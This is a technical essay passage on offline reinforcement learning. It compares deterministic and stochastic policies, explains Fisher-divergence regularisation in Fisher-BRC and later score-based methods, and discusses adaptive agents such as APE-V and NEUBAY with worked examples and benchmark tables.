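If randomness were essential to offline learning, deterministic methods should do badly. One of the simplest does well. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an online algorithm whose policy gives a single action for each state, and added a cloning term. The resulting method, TD3+BC, maximises the average over the dataset of

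λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and λ sets the weight of the value estimate. With this one change to the policy update, TD3+BC matched leading offline algorithms on D4RL and more than halved the computing cost. In 2026 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes it as "a simple and strong baseline".

The cloning term in TD3+BC is closely related to a KL penalty. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of the same width σ is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². If the width is fixed, the policy's entropy cannot change, so the penalty affects learning only by pulling the policy towards the data. TD3+BC in effect uses this pull without an entropy bonus.

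ReBRAC, from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), builds on TD3+BC and the BRAC framework. Like TD3+BC, it uses a deterministic policy, and it penalises distance from the recorded actions in both the policy update and the Q target. These methods' strong results are good evidence that, on the usual benchmarks, penalties help mainly by keeping the agent near the data.

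Defenders of random policies can reply that little is hidden from the agent in these benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues note that the simulated robots in D4RL are deterministic, and that a wide action distribution there suggests the policy has failed to find the best action. Ghosh and colleagues found that even adapting during an episode helped little on D4RL. An agent with no important uncertainty has nothing to hedge against, so the success of TD3+BC on these tasks does not refute the argument for randomness, nor does the success of BRAC or CQL support it.

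The way researchers test stochastic policies weakens the evidence further. A Gaussian policy tested at its mean action is deterministic, whatever its entropy during training. Eysenbach and Levine observed that many papers on maximum-entropy learning report results for a deterministic version of the policy. BRAC removes most of the randomness at test time by drawing ten actions from the policy at each step and taking the one with the highest estimated value, a rule Wu and colleagues adopted from earlier methods including BCQ.

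In the binary tree, where the best memoryless policy tosses a fair coin at the top, this rule would undo the benefit of the coin. If the agent values left even slightly above right, it goes right only when all ten draws are right, so reaching a goal on the right would take 1,024 attempts on average instead of two. We cannot tell from a benchmark score obtained this way whether the policy's randomness would have helped. Finding out would require testing the same trained network both ways, as Keshari did on Procgen, on offline tasks where the data leave something important unknown.

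## Fisher divergence regularisation

The KL divergence compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action, while the Fisher divergence compares how steeply those probabilities rise or fall as the action changes. Kostrikov and colleagues used the Fisher divergence in an offline algorithm called Fisher-BRC (behaviour regularised critic), which Ghosh and colleagues cite as one of the design choices that partial observability justifies. The critic is the network that estimates Q, and the actor is the network that chooses actions. In Fisher-BRC, the actor is random because of an ordinary entropy term, although a penalty based on the Fisher divergence also looks like a good way to keep a policy random, since the divergence is very large for narrow policies.

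### Slopes instead of probabilities

When actions are continuous, a policy assigns each action a probability density. The gradient of the log density with respect to the action is called the score, and in one dimension it is simply a slope. The Fisher divergence of π from μ is the average squared difference between their scores, over actions drawn from π:

F(π, μ) = E[‖∇ log π(a|s) − ∇ log μ(a|s)‖²]

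*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) lists two other names for the Fisher divergence, relative Fisher information and score-matching distance. Its definition uses a gradient with respect to actions, so it does not apply to a choice between separate options, such as A and B in the two-state example.

Its main practical advantage is that it needs no normalising constant. The Boltzmann policy at α = 1 has the log density

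log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − log Z(s)

where Z(s) is the integral of exp(Q) over all actions. Z(s) is the same for every action, so its gradient is zero and the policy's score is just ∇Q(s, a). The KL divergence includes log Z(s), which an algorithm has to estimate by sampling when actions are continuous.

A model can learn the score of data whose density is unknown. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) sets out the identity that makes this possible, which Hyvärinen found in 2005. Minimising the squared error of a model score m(a) is equivalent to minimising the average of ∇·m + ½‖m‖² over the data. For example, if the data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model is m(a) = −ca, the average is −c + c²/2, which is lowest at the correct value, c = 1.

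A finite list of recorded actions has no density and therefore no score, so an offline algorithm must first fit a smooth model to it. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that even then, the score can be "ill-defined or highly singular" if the data lie close to a low-dimensional set. Data from a deterministic controller are an example, because they contain only one action for each state.

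### Narrow policies and separate peaks

Suppose the data and the policy are both Gaussian with mean 0. The data have standard deviation 1 and the policy has standard deviation σ. Their scores are −a and −a/σ², so the difference is a(1 − 1/σ²). Since a² averages σ² under the policy,

F = σ²(1 − 1/σ²)² = 1/σ² − 2 + σ²

KL = log(1/σ) − ½ + σ²/2

| Policy's standard deviation | Fisher divergence | KL divergence |
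|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 47.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 1.81 |
| 0.01 | 9,998 | 4.11 |

As the policy narrows towards a single action, the Fisher divergence grows like 1/σ², while the KL divergence grows only like log(1/σ). Once σ is small, each tenfold reduction in σ multiplies the Fisher divergence by about 100 but adds only about 2.3 to the KL divergence. Both are infinite for a fully deterministic policy. Direct Fisher regularisation would therefore penalise a nearly deterministic policy much more strongly than KL regularisation with the same coefficient.

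However, the Fisher divergence may not preserve a choice between distinct alternatives. Suppose the two equal groups of recorded drivers, who steer round the obstacle at about −1 and +1, each have a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy that copies only the first group has almost exactly the same score as the data wherever it acts, because the data's density there is about half the policy's, and halving a density does not change the slope of its logarithm. Its Fisher divergence from the data is therefore practically zero, while its KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69. The Fisher divergence strongly penalises a policy that steers left with too little variation, but it hardly penalises one that never goes right, even though an agent that does not know which side is open needs to keep both options.

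### How Fisher-BRC works

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit a model of μ to the data by cloning. Kostrikov and colleagues use a mixture of five Gaussians and train it with an entropy term, so the model can be more random than the data.
2. Write Q(s, a) as log μ(a|s) + O(s, a), where O is a neural network called the offset.
3. Train O to reduce the usual Bellman error plus λ · E[‖∇O(s, a)‖²], where the gradient is with respect to the action and λ is 0.1. The model of μ stays fixed.
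4. Train the actor to maximise the average of log μ(a|s) + O(s, a), plus α times its entropy.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The log μ term lowers Q for actions far from the recorded ones, because a probability density has to integrate to 1 and a well-fitted model therefore assigns those actions low density. If the offset depended only on the state, the actor's preferences between actions would come only from μ, and at α = 1 it would copy μ. If the offset were unrestricted, Q could take any shape, and extrapolation error would return. The penalty on the offset's gradient lets the offset vary with the action but discourages steep changes.

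The gradient matters because the actor improves by moving its action in the direction that raises Q, given by ∇O + ∇ log μ. In BRAC, the earlier framework for behaviour penalties, the direction is ∇Q + α∇ log μ, and ∇Q is unconstrained at actions outside the data. A large error in ∇Q there can outweigh the α∇ log μ term, which moves the action towards those likely under μ.

### The penalty as a Fisher divergence

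Let π_B be the Boltzmann policy for Q at α = 1. Its score is ∇Q, so

F(π_B, μ) = E[‖∇Q − ∇ log μ‖²] = E[‖∇O‖²]

The second equality follows from Q = log μ + O. For example, if μ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the offset is ka, the Boltzmann policy is the same Gaussian moved to mean k. The offset's slope is k, so the Fisher divergence between the two policies is k².

This derivation averages over actions from the Boltzmann policy, which take a lot of computation to sample. The implementation uses actions from the actor instead, because an actor trained with an entropy term approximates the Boltzmann policy. The actor matches that policy only if α is 1 and the actor can represent the policy's distribution. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried averaging over recorded actions, which corresponds to swapping μ and π_B in the divergence, and saw no large difference in initial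 experiments.

They also express CQL's pull on the Boltzmann policy as a KL divergence:

KL(μ‖π_B) = E[log Z(s) − Q(s, a) + log μ(a|s)], with a drawn from μ

CQL's penalty consists of the first two terms. The third does not depend on Q, so adding it would not affect training. Unlike Fisher-BRC, CQL has to estimate log Z(s). In the Fisher-BRC paper's tests, a million training steps took 16.3 hours with CQL and 6.2 hours with Fisher-BRC, which also needed 1.4 hours of cloning beforehand.

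### A test with one action

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the difference from BRAC with a problem in which the agent chooses a single action between −1 and 1. The reward is |a| − 0.125 for actions between −0.25 and 0.25, and minus infinity elsewhere, so the best actions are −0.25 and 0.25. The dataset contains 1,000 actions spread evenly between these two values.

They model μ as a Laplace distribution, whose log density falls linearly on either side of its centre, by 8 per unit of distance when fitted to these data. Suppose BRAC's reward estimate continues to rise by 1 per unit outside the data. Its objective then has a slope of 1 − 8α away from the centre, so no value of α puts the peak at 0.25. If α is above 1/8, the best action appears to be 0, the worst of the safe actions, and if α is below 1/8, it appears to be as far out as possible, where the real reward is minus infinity.

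In Fisher-BRC, the offset must rise by 9 per unit inside the data so that log μ + O rises by 1, like the reward. Outside the data, only the penalty acts on the offset and keeps it flat, so the estimate falls by 8 per unit. This puts the peaks at −0.25 and 0.25. The published curves show the same pattern, and the peaks stay near the right places for several values of λ. The example somewhat favours the method, because Kostrikov and colleagues chose the Laplace model to match the shape of the reward.

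This tests extrapolation. The agent acts once, with no hidden state, and always choosing 0.25 is as good as choosing randomly between the two ends.

### Results on D4RL

In 2021, Fisher-BRC was among the strongest methods on D4RL's simulated walking and running robots. Kostrikov and colleagues tested it on 15 datasets, using five training runs for each and ten test episodes per run. They took BRAC's scores from the benchmark's own paper and re-implemented CQL. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, published the same year, re-ran Fisher-BRC with its authors' code, also five times, and compared it with the deterministic method TD3+BC. The table averages each method's scores over three robots:

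| Source of the data | BRAC | CQL | Fisher-BRC | Fisher-BRC, re-run | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 13.5 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 7.5 |
| Partly trained policy | 53.0 | 46.2 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Training history of an agent | 15.9 | 29.2 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 33.3 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 15.7 | 91.9 | 103.6 | 96.8 | 103.7 |
| Expert | 0.9 | 107.6 | 107.9 | 99.7 | 107.9 |

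Fisher-BRC's total score over the 15 datasets was 155 points higher than CQL's, but 69 of those points came from one dataset, Hopper with data from a partly trained policy. The re-implemented CQL also scored lower on some datasets than in the original CQL paper.

The comparison with TD3+BC, whose actor is deterministic, is more informative about randomness. In the re-run, Fisher-BRC scored 974.6 in total and TD3+BC scored 979.3, a negligible difference given the variation between runs, so this level of performance did not require a stochastic actor. Fisher-BRC did better with random data and training histories, and TD3+BC did better with expert data. TD3+BC's scores also varied widely between test episodes, as did those of the other offline methods, so Fujimoto and Gu concluded that high policy entropy was unlikely to be the cause of the instability.

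Kostrikov and colleagues varied λ to measure the penalty's contribution. Without the penalty, performance collapsed on most tasks, and some runs failed numerically. With λ = 1, results improved on expert data but worsened on data from partly trained policies, because the actor stayed too close to μ. In another test, they removed log μ from Q and found that SAC with only the gradient penalty did not work offline. The penalty and the cloned model are therefore both essential, but they did not remove the actor's entropy term in either test.

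Some of the performance also came from less prominent changes. The implementation uses larger networks than standard SAC, adds 5 to every reward and leaves entropy out of the target for Q. The reward bonus matters when an episode can end early, because it makes staying upright more valuable. When Fujimoto and Gu reversed these changes, scores dropped sharply on many tasks. Because they reversed them all at once, the result does not show whether restoring entropy to the target helped or hurt.

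### Where the randomness comes from

The Gaussian example separates the effects of the penalty, the cloned model and the entropy term. If the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the offset is ka, the best actor at temperature α has mean k and standard deviation √α. A stronger penalty reduces k, which moves the actor towards the centre of the data but does not make it more random, because its standard deviation depends only on α.

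Suppose k is 0 and α is 0.01. The actor then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its Fisher divergence from the data is 98. The penalty in Fisher-BRC is still zero because the offset is flat. The penalty applies to the Boltzmann policy at α = 1, which here equals μ, rather than to the actor. It would discourage narrowing only if the offset caused it. For example, an offset of −49.5a² would give the Boltzmann policy a standard deviation of 0.1 and a penalty of 98.

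Without the entropy term, the best actor would always choose the action that maximises log μ + O, whatever the value of λ. The entropy term therefore makes the actor random, and the cloned model influences the spread of its actions. If the data have standard deviation σ, the actor has standard deviation σ√α, so its actions vary more where the recorded actions varied more.

Under special conditions, this combination can produce the right policy for an agent that can't observe all the relevant information. With a flat offset, the best actor is proportional to μ^(1/α). At α = 2 this is proportional to √μ, the best memoryless policy for the doctor's returning patients. Suppose 70% of recorded actions lie in one narrow peak and 30% in another of equal width. An actor that could represent both peaks would choose the first 60% of the time at α = 2, but 99.98% of the time at α = 0.1.

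Fisher-BRC sets α with SAC's automatic adjustment, which keeps the policy's entropy near a fixed target, rather than matching α to what the data leave unknown. The standard SAC actor is a single Gaussian squashed to fit the permitted range of actions, so it can vary its action around one route but cannot easily divide its choices between two distant routes. Fisher-BRC also leaves entropy out of the target for Q, so the actor gets no credit for reaching states where it can act randomly later. The results on full maximum-entropy learning therefore do not carry over directly to Fisher-BRC.

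Kostrikov and colleagues developed Fisher-BRC to control extrapolation error, and their experiments address that problem. They do not compare the same trained actor with and without random actions, or vary how much information is hidden. Ghosh and colleagues do not compare Fisher-BRC with their adaptive agent on D4RL. Ghosh and colleagues' claim about stochastic regularisation may hold for a suitably chosen entropy term, but Fisher-BRC's results are not evidence for it.

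### Later methods based on scores

Several later methods use scores to keep a policy close to the data, usually with a diffusion or flow model of μ. *SMAC* (2026) is the closest to Fisher-BRC. It trains Q with a penalty on

‖∇Q(s, a) − α(s) · score(s, a)‖²

where α(s) is a learned scale for each state and the score comes from a diffusion model that favours actions from successful episodes. Half the actions in the penalty come from the actor and half are uniformly random, so the penalty also shapes Q far from the data. The aim is a Q network that an online algorithm can continue to train without an initial drop in performance. SMAC switched smoothly to online learning on all six tasks tested. On four of them it reduced regret, the total shortfall from the best return during online training, by 34–58% compared with the best alternative.

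*Fisher Decorator* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples an action from a flow model of μ and adds a learned shift δ. For small shifts, it approximates the KL divergence from μ by ½E[(δ · score)²]. In one dimension, a constant shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005 if the data are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, but 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.1. The policy can therefore move further where the recorded actions varied more. Its randomness comes mainly from the flow model, since the shift is a fixed function of the state and the sampled action.

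Recent papers differ on where to apply the regulariser. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) removes behaviour regularisation from the Q target and relies on a flow policy trained to stay close to the data. Fisher-BRC, by contrast, regularises the policy towards μ entirely through Q.

A score-based penalty can also train a deterministic policy. *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced SRPO, whose policy follows the sum of Q's gradient and a multiple of the data's score. As in TD3+BC, this amounts to a KL penalty without its entropy term. Chen and colleagues consider diffusion policies "excessively stochastic" because these policies often need dozens of candidate actions to find a good one. SRPO chooses actions at least 25 times faster than the diffusion methods they tested.

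Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the policy random. Their method, BDPO, compares the policy's diffusion model with μ's at every denoising step. Each step is Gaussian, so its KL divergence is the squared distance between the two models' means divided by twice the variance. Those means depend on the scores, so the sum over steps is similar to a weighted sum of Fisher divergences at different noise levels. Gao and colleagues prove that this penalty gives the same optimal policy as an ordinary KL penalty on the final action.

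These methods have surpassed the 2021 results, although newer papers use revised datasets, so the scores are not directly comparable. TD3+BC allows a rough comparison because, in 2021, it scored 70.3 and Fisher-BRC scored 70.2 on the nine kinds of walking-robot dataset that the later papers use. The table also includes IDQL, which draws candidate actions from a diffusion model and selects among them by estimated value.

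| Method | Final policy | Walking robots | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | deterministic | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| IDQL | selected from random candidates | 82.1 | 79.1 |
| SRPO | deterministic | 87.1 | 73.6 |
| BDPO | random | 94.7 | 83.7 |

SRPO and IDQL have almost identical Q networks and models of μ, so they allow a fairly close comparison of two ways to choose an action. SRPO's deterministic policy did better than IDQL with the walking robots and worse in the mazes. But IDQL's selection rule removes much of its randomness, so its advantage in the mazes may not come from acting randomly.

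Gao and colleagues compared policies more directly by replacing BDPO's diffusion policy with a Gaussian one and a deterministic one, tuning the penalty separately for each. The simpler policies generally learned faster but often ended with lower scores. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of representing varied data with a single peak, which would be a disadvantage even if the agent knew everything about its environment.

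## Policies that adapt during an episode compared with random ones

An agent often learns more about its environment as it acts. An adaptive policy can use this information within the same episode, but a memoryless policy, random or not, cannot. Ghosh and colleagues' 2022 paper is mainly about adaptive policies and covers random ones only briefly. Its main example shows how large the difference between the two can be.

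### A corridor with an unknown exit

An agent starts at position 0 in a corridor with positions from −n to n. Each step moves it one position left or right and gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. The exit is at n in one possible environment and at −n in the other. No recorded trajectory reaches either end, so the agent assigns the two environments equal probability.

The best adaptive policy walks to one end and, if it finds no exit there, turns round and walks to the other. It needs n steps if its first choice is correct and 3n if it is wrong, or 2n on average. One bit of memory is enough, because the agent can repeat its last move until it reaches a closed end, where the only possible move is back into the corridor.

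A deterministic memoryless agent can reach only one of the two ends. If it always goes right and the exit is on the left, it reaches the closed end, has to step back, moves right again, and repeats these two moves forever.

An agent that tosses a fair coin at every position gets out eventually. If d is its distance from the closed end, the expected number of steps remaining is

T(d) = (2n)² − d²

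Inside the corridor the walk is fair, so T(d) equals 1 plus the average of T(d − 1) and T(d + 1). At the closed end, T(0) equals 1 + T(1). The agent starts at d = n, so it needs 3n² steps on average. If it could also waste steps by pushing against the closed end, the average would be 3n² + n.

| Policy | Average steps, n = 10 | Average steps, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | no limit | no limit |
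| Fair coin at every position | 300 | 30,000 |
| One end, then the other (needs memory) | 20 | 200 |

Ghosh and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy loses at least n²/2 on average. That bound is loose, because no memoryless policy does much better than the fair coin. The problem is symmetric, so it is enough to consider policies that treat both halves of the corridor alike. Number the gaps between neighbouring positions from 1 to n, outwards from the centre. Give gap i a weight wᵢ, and let the agent choose between the two gaps next to it in proportion to their weights. The average loss is then

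3n + Σ (4wᵢ/wⱼ + 2wⱼ/wᵢ), summed over all pairs with i < j

With equal weights, every pair adds 6 and the total is 3n². Whatever the weights, each pair adds at least 4√2, or about 5.66, so an agent that drifts slightly outwards reduces the total by less than 6%.

Randomness was much more effective in the binary tree than in the corridor. In the tree, the agent only had to choose at random once, at the top, because its position then showed which way it had gone. In the corridor, the agent passes through the same positions on the way out and on the way back, but needs to move in opposite directions. It therefore has to randomise at every position between the ends, and most of its steps cancel out.

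### Turning back from a side street

Ghosh and colleagues also describe a driver whose data come mostly from main roads, with a few trips on a side street that may be faster. A pessimistic policy keeps to main roads, while an adaptive one tries the side street and turns back if conditions there are bad.

Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes. The side street takes 15 if it is clear, but it is blocked half the time. When it is blocked, the driver sees the blockage after five minutes and needs another five to return to the junction, which looks the same as before.

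| Choice at the junction | Clear | Blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the main road | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always the side street | 15 | never arrives | no limit |
| Side street with probability 0.18 | 27.3 | 32.2 | 29.7 |
| Side street once, then the main road (needs memory) | 15 | 40 | 27.5 |

Compared with the main road, the best random policy saves about 15 seconds and a policy with memory saves two and a half minutes. A memoryless driver cannot try the side street often, because after turning back they are as likely to enter it again as when they first arrived.

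In both examples, the agent needs to remember only what it has learned about the environment. Ghosh and colleagues prove this in general. The best policy needs the current state and, for each possible environment, the ratio of its present probability to its probability after training. In the corridor, both ratios start at 1. When the agent finds the right-hand end closed, the ratio for an exit on the right falls to 0 and the ratio for an exit on the left rises to 2. The policy can go right while both ratios are 1 and left after they change, with no randomness. The current state and these ratios together serve as the belief state.

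### How APE-V adapts

Calculating the ratios exactly requires a probability for every transition in every possible environment. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called APE-V (Adaptive Policies with Ensembles of Value Functions). It trains several Q networks, each of which represents one possible environment, and gives each network a weight. The weights are equal at the start of an episode and change after every step:

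1. The agent acts in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′.
2. For each network k, the algorithm computes the prediction error, Q_k(s, a) − r − γQ_k(s′, a′).
3. It multiplies the network's weight by exp(−error²), then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.
4. The policy takes the new weights as an input and favours actions with a high weighted average of the Q values.

Suppose two networks start with weights of 0.5, and after one step their errors are 1.5 and 0.1. The weights become 0.10 and 0.90, so the second network now largely determines what the agent does.

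During training, the algorithm combines recorded transitions with randomly drawn weights, which prepares the policy for any belief the agent may hold later. The target for Q uses the weights as they would be after the transition, so the value of an action includes the benefit of what the agent would learn from it. The agent can therefore choose an action partly to gain information.

The squared error is a stand-in for the log-probability of the transition, and it depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the example were ten times smaller, the errors would be 0.15 and 0.01, and the weights would barely move, to 0.494 and 0.506, even though the evidence about the environment would be the same. Entropy regularisation has a similar weakness, since the policy it produces also depends on the reward scale.

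### Locked doors

The clearest test of APE-V takes place in a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. The agent sees its position and a photograph of an aeroplane, car, ship or lorry, and the kind of vehicle determines which door opens. It has 50 steps to get out. The task is an MDP, but the agent trains on a limited set of photographs and may misread a new one. If a deterministic memoryless agent misreads the photograph, it walks to the wrong door and pushes against it until time runs out. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that some form of random sampling could also help the agent get out.

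In the experiment, adaptive policies did better than both random and pessimistic ones, and APE-V had the highest success rate. Adding APE-V's weight update to networks trained without it also helped a great deal, though less than training for adaptation from the start. The trained agent walked less because it tried nearby doors first instead of trying doors in order of probability.

In this task, APE-V always takes the action with the highest weighted value, so its policy is deterministic once the weights are known. Its success is direct evidence that an agent with memory can handle this kind of uncertainty without random actions.

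The pessimistic agent valued each action at the average of the five networks' estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation. It did worse than a single network, often stopping before it had tried any door. Suppose one network values going right at 10 and going up at 0, a second has these values reversed, and both value standing still at 4. Each move has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0 for each move and 4 for standing still. Standing still was the best memoryless choice in the earlier three-action problem, where a wrong switch carried a large penalty. Here a wrong door wastes only a few steps, while an agent that stands still never gets out.

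Ghosh and colleagues also grouped the photographs by how many of the five networks classified them correctly. An agent that averaged the networks did worse once most of them were wrong. The adaptive agent could often succeed when only one was right, because after each locked door it gave less weight to the networks that had favoured that door.

### Mazes and simulated robots

The gains were smaller on harder tasks. In an offline version of the Procgen maze game, the agents learned from 200 or 1,000 mazes and then had 500 steps to solve each new one. APE-V used just two networks. The table gives the share of new mazes solved, averaged over four training runs:

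| Method | 200 training mazes | 1,000 training mazes |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
| Pessimistic | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.04 |
| APE-V | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |

The advantage is uncertain with 1,000 mazes because the error ranges overlap. It is clearer with 200 mazes, where the data leave more unknown. All three methods solved at least 92% of the training mazes. The comparison does not include a memoryless agent that acts at random, although LEEP and Keshari's tests suggest that random actions can matter in Procgen.

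On D4RL, Ghosh and colleagues built APE-V on SAC-N, a pessimistic version of SAC that uses the lowest of N value estimates. Over the five datasets in their main comparison, APE-V averaged 81.1 and SAC-N 80.0. They found the two equivalent on data from random policies or with expert demonstrations, which they think gives an agent little to adapt to. On one walking-robot dataset, the adaptive policy still did better than any single member of the ensemble, so changing the weights during the episode had some value.

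APE-V is stochastic on D4RL. It has a separate policy for each member of the ensemble and chooses among them with probabilities equal to the current weights. Its randomness therefore depends on its uncertainty and decreases as one member gains weight. Because each member is pessimistic, the D4RL results do not show how well an agent does if it simply averages over the possible environments.

### Averaging without pessimism

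NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), which Ni and colleagues introduced in their work on learning without explicit conservatism, comes closer to such a test. It trains 100 models of the environment and an agent with a recurrent neural network, whose memory can span a whole episode. The agent practises in a single model throughout each imagined trajectory, as in the epistemic POMDP, so it can learn to work out which model it is in. On the slot machine with one unrecorded arm, the trained agent tried the unknown arm and then kept whichever arm seemed better.

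In longer problems, removing the pessimism brings back extrapolation error. Ni and colleagues control it with long imagined trajectories. After H imagined steps, the target for Q is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ · Q(last situation, next action)

The rewards come from the model and only the final term comes from the Q network, so any overestimate by the Q network is multiplied by γᴴ, where H is the number of steps. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the error remains after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512.

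Model errors grow as a trajectory gets longer, so NEUBAY stops a trajectory when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also normalises the signals inside each model, which limits how far one step can move the predicted state. With both measures, most tasks had many trajectories of 64 to 512 steps. A stricter limit on how much the predictions could differ cut trajectories to about 1 to 10 steps, the length many earlier methods used. The average score on D4RL's walking robots then fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the agent greatly overestimated its returns.

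Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and compared it with other methods that learn a model of the environment, most of them conservative:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best other model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score so far on seven datasets, with a statistically significant lead on three. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 medium-quality datasets that covered a narrow range of behaviour. ReBRAC, which learns no model and uses a deterministic policy, scored 35.2 on the robot hand, higher than any model-based method.

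In further tests, Ni and colleagues either added a penalty for uncertainty or removed the agent's memory. The scores for the last two benchmarks leave out datasets on which NEUBAY scored close to zero:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Small penalty | Large penalty | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots | 80.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL walking robots | 64.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| D4RL robot hand | 42.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
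| D4RL AntMaze | 43.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

Memory made little difference to the walking robots, and on NeoRL the agent without memory scored slightly higher. In AntMaze, almost all of the performance depended on memory. The agent there also cannot see the exact position of the goal, which varies within a small region, so the environment itself is partially observable.

Pessimism greatly improved some scores, although the averages don't show it. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper data from a partly trained policy, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on human demonstrations with a pen. Each task needed a different penalty. The comparison also favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings for that version first and kept most of them fixed when they added a penalty. They chose those settings by testing in the real environment, which is common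 on these benchmarks but impossible for a user who can learn only from a fixed dataset.

NEUBAY's robot agents use both memory and randomness, so they don't clearly show that memory can replace randomness. Ni and colleagues assume a deterministic policy when they analyse long trajectories, but they train these agents with a variant of SAC that has a random policy and an entropy bonus. For AntMaze, they tried three entropy targets, and the lowest worked best overall. That target is −10 per action dimension, the entropy of a uniform distribution over a range about 0.00005 wide, so it allows an almost deterministic policy. According to the theory, an agent with full memory has no reason to randomise its actions, and the entropy bonus may have helped only by making training easier.

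### Keeping untried actions possible

In a position paper from September 2026, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni and colleagues give another reason to keep some probability on actions that the data do not cover. They argue that many agents keep improving after offline training, so a good offline policy should be easy to improve. They call such a policy an adaptive policy prior. It needs memory, and it must explore and be able to correct its own mistakes.

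Pessimistic training can slow later improvement. An agent that learns by sampling its own actions tries an action that has probability 0.01 about once every 100 visits to a state. If offline training has reduced the probability to one in a million, the agent needs about a million visits to try the action once, even if the action is good. Ni and colleagues cite evidence from language models that further reinforcement learning often changes how frequently a model uses behaviours it already has, and seldom produces new ones. The range of behaviour may even narrow during this further training.

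This argument supports random policies but not every regulariser that produces them. A KL penalty rules out unrecorded actions, while an entropy bonus allows them but doesn't distinguish those that might be valuable from those that are almost certainly useless.

An agent with memory can also explore without randomness. Suppose one arm of a slot machine pays 0.5 on every pull. A second, untried arm has a 10% chance of paying 1 every time and otherwise pays nothing. Trying the second arm once earns 0.4 less on average than pulling the safe one. If it turns out to be good, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on each later pull, so the trial is worthwhile with ten or more pulls left. With 100 pulls, a deterministic policy that tries the new arm first and then keeps the better one earns 54.55 on average, compared with 50 from the safe arm. A memoryless agent should never pull the new arm, because it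 could not act on what it found.

Random exploration is therefore most useful to agents that learn from later experience by updating their policies but don't plan which actions to test. Ni and colleagues include these agents in their proposal, along with ones that adapt through memory or by planning ahead. They point out that existing benchmarks rarely measure improvement after training, and suggest adding up an agent's rewards over several episodes in the same environment.

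Ni and colleagues argue that when further experience is limited or expensive to collect, offline training may leave a policy with too narrow a range of actions for later online learning to recover from. They accept that when experience is plentiful, offline training should just provide a stable starting point and leave adaptation to online learning.

### Where exploring is dangerous

In all the examples that favour adaptation, the agent can recover from a mistake. If it chooses a wrong door or a blocked street, it loses some time and can then try something else. But a patient may not recover from the wrong drug, and a car may be unable to continue after a collision.

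Suppose a bad result from the slot machine's untried arm costs L instead of paying nothing. With 100 pulls, an agent that tries the arm earns 54.55 − 0.9L on average, so it should avoid the arm if L is more than about 5. An agent that maximises the average can therefore be cautious too, provided its beliefs are accurate. If L is 10 and the agent wrongly gives the untried arm a 60% chance of being good, it tries the arm because it expects to earn 75.8. The true average is 45.55, less than the 50 it would have earned from the safe arm. A pessimistic agent stays with the safe arm whatever probability it gives the untried arm of being good.

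This is a strong argument for pessimism in offline learning, because the agent's beliefs are least reliable where data are missing. Ni and colleagues accept much of it. Their position paper describes conservatism as a natural fit for high-stakes uses and acknowledges that adaptive agents may need a moderate amount. In their work on NEUBAY, they suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

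They also offer a theoretical argument against relying on the worst case. A standard way to judge a dataset is to ask how wrong a possible model is along the policy's route, compared with how wrong it is on the data. Suppose one model has an error of 0.02 along the route and 0.01 on the data, a ratio of 2. Another fits the data perfectly but has an error of 0.5 along the route, so its ratio is infinite. A worst-case analysis uses the infinite ratio and guarantees nothing. If the second model has a posterior probability of 10%, averaging the errors before dividing gives

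(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.01) = 7.6

Ni and colleagues use this difference to prove that, for some datasets, the Bayes-optimal policy does better in the real environment than the worst-case policy. The theorem assumes that the real environment is among those the agent considers possible, and it does not show how common such datasets are. It compares expected returns, so it does not settle whether a higher average justifies a small chance of serious harm.
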